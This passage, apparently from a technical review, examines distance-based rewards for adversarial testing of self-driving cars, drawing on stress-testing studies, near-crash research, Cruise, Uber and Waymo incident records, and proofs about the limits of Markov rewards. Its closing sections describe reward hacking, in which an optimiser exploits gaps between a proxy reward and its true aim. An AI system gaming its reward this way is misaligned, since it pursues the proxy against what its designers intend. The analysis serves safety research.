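The final penalty is 12,000 for an episode that ends with a 2-metre gap and 16,000 for one that ends with a 6-metre gap. This difference guides the search before it has found any collisions. Once it has found some, the third part of the reward favours collisions that require the least unusual behaviour. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the distance term as a heuristic that can greatly speed up training. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) sets the term's weight to zero in the two harder of its three scenarios.

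Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with tree search, which builds up a branching record of possible action sequences. With one pedestrian starting near the road, deep reinforcement learning found a collision with a total reward of −62 after 800,000 simulator steps. Tree search reached −131 and needed 491 million steps, but that count is the average for a single run multiplied by 100, to allow for the repeated runs needed for a reliable result.

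When the pedestrian started further back, the highest-reward collision scored −1.7, so it involved almost no unusual behaviour. The pedestrian walked into the road, and the car hit them because its driving rules ignored anyone who had not yet left the kerb. Koren and colleagues blame the car for this collision and the pedestrians for those in their other two scenarios, where the highest rewards were −62 and −52. This makes sense, because a collision that needs nothing unusual from anyone else is more likely to be the car's fault. But what counts as unusual depends on a crude model in which pedestrians, on average, keep walking in a straight line whatever the car does.

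Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method to roads with several lanes. They base the reward on the estimated probability that the vehicles' paths will lead to a collision, and also encourage the surrounding vehicles to drive safely around one another. They report that this finds complicated failures better than the earlier version.

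### An adversarial car

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, gave control of just one other car to the tester. Their experiment takes place on a two-lane road in highway-env. The adversarial car starts in front of the tested one, with a copy of its policy, so it already knows how to drive. Training then adds a reward for getting closer:

reward for closeness = 1 / (1 + distance)

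This gives a reward of 0.1 at 9 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. The adversary receives it only while the gap is closing and the cars are not moving sideways relative to each other. It loses reward if it pulls away and receives a bonus for a collision. To discourage wild driving that no car could avoid, Doreste and colleagues also kept the original rewards for speed and for using the right-hand lane.

The researchers trained ten adversaries and tested each in ten runs of 2,000 episodes. The tested car collided in 95 per cent of episodes on average, compared with 39 per cent when the car in front acted at random. With an ordinary rule-based car in front, similarly trained cars had collided in about 1 per cent of episodes.

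Doreste and colleagues then retrained the tested car against the adversary, and the car stopped colliding altogether. It had learned to slow to 20 m/s, the lowest speed in the simulation. The adversary could not go any slower either, so the gap between them stopped shrinking. On a real road the vehicle in front can stop, so driving at 20 m/s would not be enough to avoid a collision.

Other adversaries have found less useful ways to stay close. *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020) describes one whose reward also depended on its distance to the tested car. Without several extra reward terms, it learned to drive in circles at top speed and block the road.

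### Whose fault the collision is

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran the standard form of adaptive stress testing on two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25 failures it found, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had stopped well before the crossing. An engineer can learn almost nothing from such a failure, because the car had already stopped as it should.

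One remedy is to restrict the adversary. In *ARC* (2021), a lead vehicle earns reward for shortening the headway of the car behind it, but cannot brake harder than 6 m/s². The paper treats every resulting collision as preventable. This is reasonable when the car behind can choose its following distance, but the braking limit would not prevent an unfair cut-in.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) handles cut-ins by checking the gap when the adversary starts its manoeuvre, and counts a collision as valid only if that gap was at least a calculated safe distance. The adversary receives a reward for getting closer than the safe distance, a bonus of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. On tested cars from Doreste and colleagues' study, an adversary with the earlier reward found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed the adversary's actions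 in advance. An adversary with the new reward found more than either. Humeniuk and colleagues then replayed the adversary's successful actions from different starting positions and speeds, which produced 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures for the same total number of tests.

The standard for a fair test is relatively low. For two cars both travelling at 25 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of 10 metres, a headway of 0.4 seconds. It assumes that an automated car reacts in 0.2 seconds, so a human driver may not have been able to avoid some of the collisions counted as valid.

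Another approach is to replay the collision with a different driver in the tested car's place. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a model of a careful and competent driver based on a United Nations regulation. The other vehicle repeats its movements exactly. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the original collision to the tested system. The table compares their method, CARS, with two published generators and a rule-based method that steers a vehicle to intercept the tested car.

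| Method | Collisions attributed to the tested system |
|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% |
| CARS with a simpler model of the adversary's movements | 45.2% |
| CARS | 88.7% |

CARS also rewards its adversary for closeness, so a distance objective need not produce mostly unfair collisions. The last two rows suggest that it matters how realistically the adversary can move. The choice of reference driver matters too, since the figure for CARS is 79.7 per cent with one alternative model and 97.1 per cent with another. All these models can only brake, so the method does not count a collision against a car that could have avoided it only by steering. This may help explain why the figure fell to 57.5 per cent at roundabouts.

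Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simpler check on collisions in scenarios written by a language model. They call a collision avoidable if, at any point in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. By this measure, 40 per cent of collisions were avoidable in one set-up and 80 per cent in the other, which used a different speed policy for the tested car, giving an average of 60 per cent. The check can also miss collisions that better driving would have prevented. A car that tailgates at 30 m/s may have too little room to stop at any point in those two seconds, so the collision could count as unavoidable even though the car had closed the gap.

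Benchmarks often assign fault by the type of contact, without a replay. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the tested car is at fault if it drives into something ahead, but not if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stationary. Sideways contact counts against it only during a lane change. These rules are easy to apply, but they make the car at fault for hitting a vehicle that cut in a metre ahead. Every contact with a vulnerable road user also counts as the car's fault. If that rule overrides the one for stationary cars, a stopped car would be at fault when a pedestrian walks into it.

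### Many copies of one crash

A distance objective does not reward the tester for finding a second kind of crash. Once a search has found an easy way to bring two road users together, small variations on it score just as well. Corso and colleagues obtained 25 failures, all of one type. On the straight road and the right turn, Giamattei and colleagues' agent mostly made the front vehicle hit an obstacle on the right.

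MORLOT avoids duplicates by keeping only the shortest successful test for each requirement. Its final set therefore contains at most six tests. A rear-end collision and a sideswipe would violate the same requirement, so MORLOT would keep only the shorter of the two tests.

Corso and colleagues instead rewarded each new failure according to how far its paths were from those of earlier failures. They again found 25 failures. In four, the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six, one car came too close to the other. Pedestrians still caused the remaining 15. In a separate experiment, they replaced the distance term with the share of time steps in which the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken those rules. In most of the resulting failures, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time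 steps. They left combining the two rewards to later work.

Testers can also sort the failures afterwards. Humeniuk and colleagues describe each one as a sequence of events, such as "the adversary cuts in, then brakes", and group similar sequences. About 200 distinct failures per tested car fell into roughly 12 patterns, including late braking and changing lanes into a neighbouring vehicle.

In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) let the tester choose the type of collision and the time until it happens. They trained their generator on recorded drives they had altered to produce a balanced mix of five collision types. This prevents one type from filling the test suite, but the tester still has to think of a type before asking for it.

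## Evidence from real roads

Proximity penalties and searches for small gaps both rely on the assumption that a car is more likely to hit something if it often comes close to things. Traffic researchers have tested this assumption on real roads, because crashes are too rare to compare drivers or junctions by crash counts alone. They use time to collision and similar measurements as substitutes for crash counts, and call them surrogate safety measures. They usually set a threshold and count every encounter below it as a conflict. For time to collision, thresholds range from 1.5 seconds for a severe conflict to 4 seconds for an uncomfortable one.

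Another common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps off a patch of road and a car drives over it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Unlike time to collision, it can register a near miss between two road users who were never on course to collide. But it can't be measured until the second road user has arrived, so it is better for reviewing recorded drives than for controlling a moving car.

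### Near misses and crashes by the same drivers

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors to record people's ordinary driving. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, analysed 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from the 100-Car study, an American study of this kind. A crash meant any contact that measurably transferred energy. A near-crash meant that someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

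Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. In Guo and colleagues' model, each additional near-crash multiplies a driver's expected number of crashes by 1.23. The model predicts 0.10 crashes over the study for a driver with no near-crashes and 0.81 for a driver with ten. People who drive further will tend to have more of both, so mileage may explain part of this link unless the model adjusts for it.

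Crashes and near-crashes also rose and fell together across age groups, lighting, weather and road surfaces. A straight line explained at least 91 per cent of the variation in each case. This evidence is weaker than it looks if the figures are simple counts, because most driving takes place in good weather, which would raise both counts. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes is a better test. It did not differ significantly by gender, age, lighting or weather, but it did differ by traffic density, road surface and road alignment. A near-crash therefore doesn't carry the same risk on every surface, although a proximity penalty with a single weight would treat them all alike.

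Drivers reacted in 95 per cent of near-crashes but 66 per cent of crashes. The difference was greatest in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in five of 14 crashes. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action. It still matters for testing, because the automated equivalent of a driver who does not react would be a car that fails to recognise an obstacle, and near misses in which the car recognised the obstacle late may be a poor guide to that fault.

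Guo and colleagues found no evidence that crashes and near-crashes had different causes. Both had about two contributing factors on average, such as a drowsy driver or an icy road. They recommended using near-crashes when a study has too few crashes, but warned that adding them makes each risk factor look less dangerous than it does in crash data alone. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* reached a less favourable result with the same data. Using two statistical methods, it found a severe discrepancy between crashes and near-crashes in which the car hit, or was about to hit, the vehicle in front. This may be partly because drivers reacted differently.

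*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database and the Crash, Near-Crash* reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in about 5.5 million trip files from SHRP 2, a larger American study. That is 1.7 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study. Such a large gap probably has more to do with how researchers looked for events than with how people drove. The SHRP 2 researchers ran a dozen automatic triggers and checked the results by hand. A trigger based on braking produced the highest percentage of valid events.

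These studies therefore provide better evidence about emergency manoeuvres than about closeness itself. A driver who tailgated for an hour without having to brake hard would have no near-crashes under the 100-Car definition, but would receive a distance penalty for the whole hour.

The severity of a near miss also matters. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used raters to score the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling moderate and severe events, but left better surrogates for extreme crashes to future research. The evidence is therefore weakest for extreme crashes, which a safety tester would most want to predict.

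### Estimating crashes that have not happened

A list of near misses does not by itself give a crash rate. Researchers can estimate the rate by fitting a regression that relates near misses to crash records from the same roads. They can also estimate it without crash records by using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any on record.

Suppose researchers collect every encounter with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. For each one, they calculate how far it fell below the threshold, so an encounter at 1.2 seconds has an excess of 0.3. A crash is a time to collision of zero, which is an excess of 1.5. They then fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

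probability that the excess is greater than x = (1 + ξx / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The number σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). Setting x = 1.5 gives the estimated probability that a conflict ends in a crash. The table uses σ = 0.2.

| ξ | Average time to collision in a conflict | Estimated crashes per 1,000 conflicts |
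|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.32 s | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1.30 s | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 s | 3.7 |

The average conflict is almost the same in all three rows, but the highest crash estimate is nearly 4,000 times the lowest. Researchers need a lot of data on the closest encounters to tell these curves apart. They also have to assume that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses, which is doubtful if many crashes happen because the driver never reacted.

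*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning Based Microsimulation* (2026) applies this method to simulated traffic. It cites earlier studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression.

Researchers have begun to use data from automated vehicles in the same way. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes two studies by Anis and colleagues. The first calculated time to collision in two dimensions from the vehicles' own sensor data, and used extreme value models to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The second added near misses between vehicles and roadside infrastructure, so it covered something like border distance as well as vehicle distance. Both studies estimate crash risk but do not provide a rule for controlling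 a car.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

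Waymo does the analysis itself, but uses crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It raises the injury figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The comparison leaves out freeways and crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anything.

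Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per mile was falling.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo reports that its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and seven with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 404 and 93. But its cars also had 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half of their total, where human drivers would have had 169. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and the Waymo car may have been the vehicle in front. A penalty for closeness to the vehicle ahead would do little to prevent a Waymo car from being hit from behind.

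Cars with a very low crash rate may still drive dangerously without crashing. Recall filings and accident investigations cover some of these faults, but they are not a random sample. Companies must report crashes, whereas a car that illegally passes a school bus may go unnoticed unless a camera records it. The cases below therefore cannot show what share of all faults a distance signal would miss.

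These records also do not show what reward, if any, the companies used to train their software. They can show only what a distance signal would have registered, not whether a proximity penalty would have prevented the fault.

### Collisions with a shrinking gap

Several recalls followed collisions that a distance signal would have registered. In March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise explains that the rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section. The software predicted that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

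The gap to the bus kept shrinking until the collision, so a search for small gaps behind buses could have led a tester towards this fault. A signal based on the software's own prediction would have been less reliable, because a bus that appears to be moving away does not seem close to being hit.

Two Waymo cars made a similar mistake in Phoenix in December 2023, hitting the same pickup within minutes of each other. *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* (Gilboy, 2024) reports that a tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes, and that the software misjudged the direction of travel. Here too, the distance to the nearest vehicle would have fallen before each collision.

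KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries. To register these, a distance signal would have to include fixed objects as well as vehicles and lane borders.

The clearest case for a distance signal involves pedestrians. When NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023, it had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A reward function that penalises closeness to pedestrians could count an encroachment even if no one was injured.

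Cruise's cars also sometimes braked unexpectedly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, a road user following closely might then run into the back of the car. A signal that measured only the gap ahead would register an improvement, but a two-sided reward like Wang and colleagues' would also register the shrinking gap behind.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software classified her and the position it assigned her. The table shows five moments from that sequence, with distances to the point of impact estimated from the car's recorded speeds.

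| Seconds before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Travelling in the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would keep crossing.

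A straight-line distance penalty with a range of 40 metres would have started about 2.1 seconds before impact, however the software classified her. At 44 miles per hour, the car needed 28 metres to stop at the strongest braking the software allowed. That would have left 12 metres, or 0.6 seconds, for the car to react and build up braking force.

Other distance signals would have started later. Makantasis and colleagues used a penalty limited to the car's own lane. A version covering all objects would have started 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software placed the pedestrian partly in the car's path. A time to collision based on the predicted paths would have given no earlier warning either. If testers had calculated it from her actual movement, it would have fallen steadily from the moment the car detected her.

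The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash but did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second, partly to avoid stopping for false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. A distance signal could have registered the approaching danger, but the car's response also depended on Uber's decisions to delay braking and rely on the operator.

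### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines two external investigations into a detailed timeline.

The first fault came before either collision. As the pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane on her way to the Nissan's, the Cruise car more than doubled its speed. Its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action needed for the person's safety. A distance signal might have registered little at this stage, because she left the lane more than five seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

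After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, she entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it. The car was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour, so the time to collision was about 0.8 seconds. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car barely slowed before impact. Both distance and time to collision would have shown the danger, though only just before the collision.

The car then stopped, set off again a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise says that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over out of traffic, when it should have kept the car where it was.

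The car was already touching her, so the distance between them could not have fallen further to warn of the dragging. A signal based on the objects the software was tracking might have missed her entirely. Her feet and lower legs were in one camera's view throughout, but after the collision the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

A simulator can also make this fault impossible to find. In highway-env, a collision ends the episode, so a test of this sequence would record the collision but stop before the car drove off.

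Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's would have between 3 and 27 such collisions.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and stay stopped while its red lights flash. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them too soon.

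In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes determined that a waiting Waymo car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

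Vehicle distance would usually fall as the car passed the bus, but it would fall by the same amount if the car passed an ordinary bus in the same position, so it cannot be used to tell a legal pass from an illegal one. The car also does not have to approach a lane border.

The highway formula given at the start would favour the violation over waiting. With w = 1 and a safe distance of 40 metres, a car waiting 5 metres from a school bus loses 0.875 per second, or 8.75 over ten seconds. If it drove past at 10 m/s, it would gain 0.33 per second for speed and soon be far enough away to avoid the penalty.

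A distance signal would do better if a child was in the road. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin, including one in which a car stopped and then moved off while a student was crossing. The car's distance to the student probably fell then. A tester who relied on distance would still miss violations when the children were on the pavement or inside the bus.

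The reasons for passing a bus also varied. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so human drivers broke the rule too.

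Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after it. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

### Closed roads, police signals and floods

Waymo's cars have also driven into closed sections of freeway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 such incidents in April and May 2026. Six were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars passed between cones that marked a closed lane.

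The cars had broken the requirement to stay out of a closed road. In Phoenix, a car could pass the sign with nothing close to it. In the Bay Area, distance to the cones would have fallen briefly if the signal included them, and distance to the lane border would have fallen as it does in any lane change. Once inside the closure, a car on an empty stretch could travel at full speed with no vehicle nearby and earn the maximum reward under the highway formula. Distance would fall only if the car approached workers or equipment.

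Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Penalising closeness to traffic could create a similar conflict, because a closed lane may have more space than an open one.

Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

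A distance signal would probably have registered the incident with the patrol vehicles. The car had to approach them to get past, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that it briefly used the shoulder, which would also have brought it closer to the road border.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. The other recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer but then lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies reports that the intersection appeared clear, the car moved forward, and a vehicle came out from behind a large obstruction. The car disobeyed the officer as soon as it moved,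 but its distance to that vehicle fell only just before impact.

A proximity penalty can miss some hazards, such as floodwater, unless the designer adds them as objects to measure distance to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. A car could drive into deep water while centred in an empty lane, without any change in its distance to a border or another vehicle.

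Distance is also a poor measure of the hazard created by blocking emergency vehicles. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that robotaxis repeatedly blocked first responders in San Francisco. A penalty that applies only within 40 metres is zero when a fire engine stops 50 metres behind a stationary robotaxi, and the same as in an ordinary traffic jam when the engine pulls up to within 2 metres. In both cases, the delay may harm someone several streets away.

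## Why no reward is likely to capture every fault

A designer could respond to the recalls by adding reward terms that penalise driving into floodwater, passing a school bus or delaying a fire engine. There are five reasons to doubt that the designer would ever cover every fault this way. Designers leave requirements out, the car cannot observe everything that matters, some rules depend on what happened earlier, a single total lets progress offset a violation, and strong optimisation exploits whatever gaps remain.

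### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A requirement with no term in the reward has no effect on the return, so Knox and colleagues check rewards for missing attributes. Passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators all have an interest in how a car drives, and Knox and colleagues point out that values and driving culture also vary by region.

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose owner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. But if it counts only the attic, the robot gets 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two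 clean rooms.

In this example, an omission is safe when everything left out matters no more in total than the least important thing included. Driving rewards can easily fail this test, because many include minor terms such as smooth steering but omit rules as serious as stopping for a school bus.

Designers can penalise every fault they can write down. In the earlier example, the car that ran the stop sign earned 8.33 and the lawful car 5.5, so a penalty above 2.83 for running the sign would put the lawful car ahead. But a penalty like this doesn't cover faults that nobody thought of. Zolfagharian and colleagues, whose test method relies partly on low rewards, say it remains challenging in most real-world settings to design a reward that captures all possible functional faults.

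### Facts that the car cannot observe

A simulator contains information that is unavailable to a car on the road, such as whether a child is standing behind a parked van. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by distinguishing the designer, who may know every detail of the environment, from the agent, which has to learn from limited perception.

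Facts hidden from the agent can still be useful in training. Suppose a child steps out from behind one van in 1,000, and the car can always avoid a collision by slowing from 15 m/s to 5 m/s for three seconds. Under the highway formula, the car loses 1 point of speed reward each time it slows down. If the penalty for hitting a child is above 1,000 points, slowing for every van has the higher average return. The agent can therefore learn to slow down for vans even though it can't see behind them.

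On a real road, nobody can calculate the part of the reward that depends on the hidden child. If the car speeds past and the child happens to stay still, the recorded reward is the same as if nobody had been there, so a tester who relied on it would miss the danger.

The designer may also be wrong about where the car will drive. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Their algorithm finds a shared reward when one exists, but the designer has to supply the list of environments.

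### Rules that depend on the past

A car must stop at a stop sign before it enters the junction. Suppose one car stops 2 metres before the line, pulls away at 2 m/s² and crosses the line at 2.8 m/s. Another car never stops and also crosses at 2.8 m/s. If the state contains only positions and speeds, both cars are in the same state as they cross, so a penalty for crossing must be the same for both. A bonus for standing still near the line would favour the car that stopped, but it could also teach the car to linger there, as some of Roach's agents did at traffic lights.

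A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples requires the agent to take a particular action in exactly one of two states. In a driving version, a van must call at exactly one of two depots, and its state does not record where it has been. The van receives a reward of a for calling at the north depot, b for calling at the south depot and 0 for driving past, with no discounting. Calling only at the north depot must earn more than calling at both, so a > a + b, which makes b negative. But calling only at the south depot must earn more than calling at neither, which makes b positive, so no reward can satisfy both conditions.

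Tasks with no suitable reward also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Adding memory to the state solves the van's problem. If the state records whether the van has visited the north depot, the reward function can reward a visit to the south depot only when the van has not visited the north one. For the stop sign, the state needs an entry that changes to "yes" when the car stops near the line and back to "no" after the car passes the junction.

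Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when a goal can be reduced to reward at all. The hypothesis, from the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

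- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

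The stop-sign rule breaks the last condition when the state does not record earlier steps. Entering the junction is better than waiting if the car has stopped, but worse if it has rolled up to the line without stopping. The earlier step therefore reverses the preference between the same two futures, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

The other four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history. The reward for each step is then how much that step changes the value of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues caution that calculating this reward generally requires complete memory, which may be too much for any real agent or observer.

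A practical designer would store only a few facts, but each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Storing the order in which four cars arrived at a four-way stop means allowing for 24 possibilities. The designer also has to know which facts will matter, such as an instruction from a police officer the car can no longer see.

### Progress that pays for a violation

Suppose the designer has listed the stop sign, added the memory and set the penalty for running the sign at 3. Stopping loses the car 2.83 in speed reward, so obeying the sign has a slightly higher return. If cross traffic makes the car wait one more second, it loses another 0.83, and running the sign now has the higher return. A car that maximises return will run the sign whenever stopping would lose it more than 3. A larger penalty raises this threshold, with the effects on caution described earlier.

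A designer could avoid deciding how much progress a violation is worth by ranking safety above progress, so that policies are compared by their violations and progress only breaks ties. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking, except in degenerate cases. More generally, they show that a rule for combining several rewards reduces to one Markov reward only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum.

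A weighted sum cannot put safety strictly first. Suppose one policy never breaks a rule and makes no progress, while another earns 1 for progress and breaks a rule with probability p. A safety-first ranking ranks the first policy higher however small p is, but a weighted sum does so only if the penalty exceeds 1/p. For a risk of one in a million, the penalty must exceed a million. Since a policy can choose its actions at random, p can be arbitrarily small, and no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

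This result concerns the ranking of all policies, but a designer may care only about the best one. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any chosen policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward could be 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for any other. But to write this reward, the designer would already have to know the right action in every state. Training also seldom finds the exact optimum in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters.

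Keeping several rewards separate lets a designer express more than combining them into one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, some reward made of several numbers picks out that set. But if safety strictly outranks every other reward, a car will stay parked whenever parking makes it even slightly less likely to break a rule than moving.

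### Gaps between a proxy and its aim

Skalse and colleagues study proxies, meaning rewards that stand in for a true aim. They call two rewards hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy and the true reward avoid this only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

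The proof is geometric. A policy's return is calculated by multiplying how often it takes each action in each state by the reward for that action, then adding up the results. For each reward function, there is therefore one direction of change in those frequencies that raises the return fastest. If this direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For example, if the proxy omits stop signs, a car might drive slightly faster overall and run slightly more signs.

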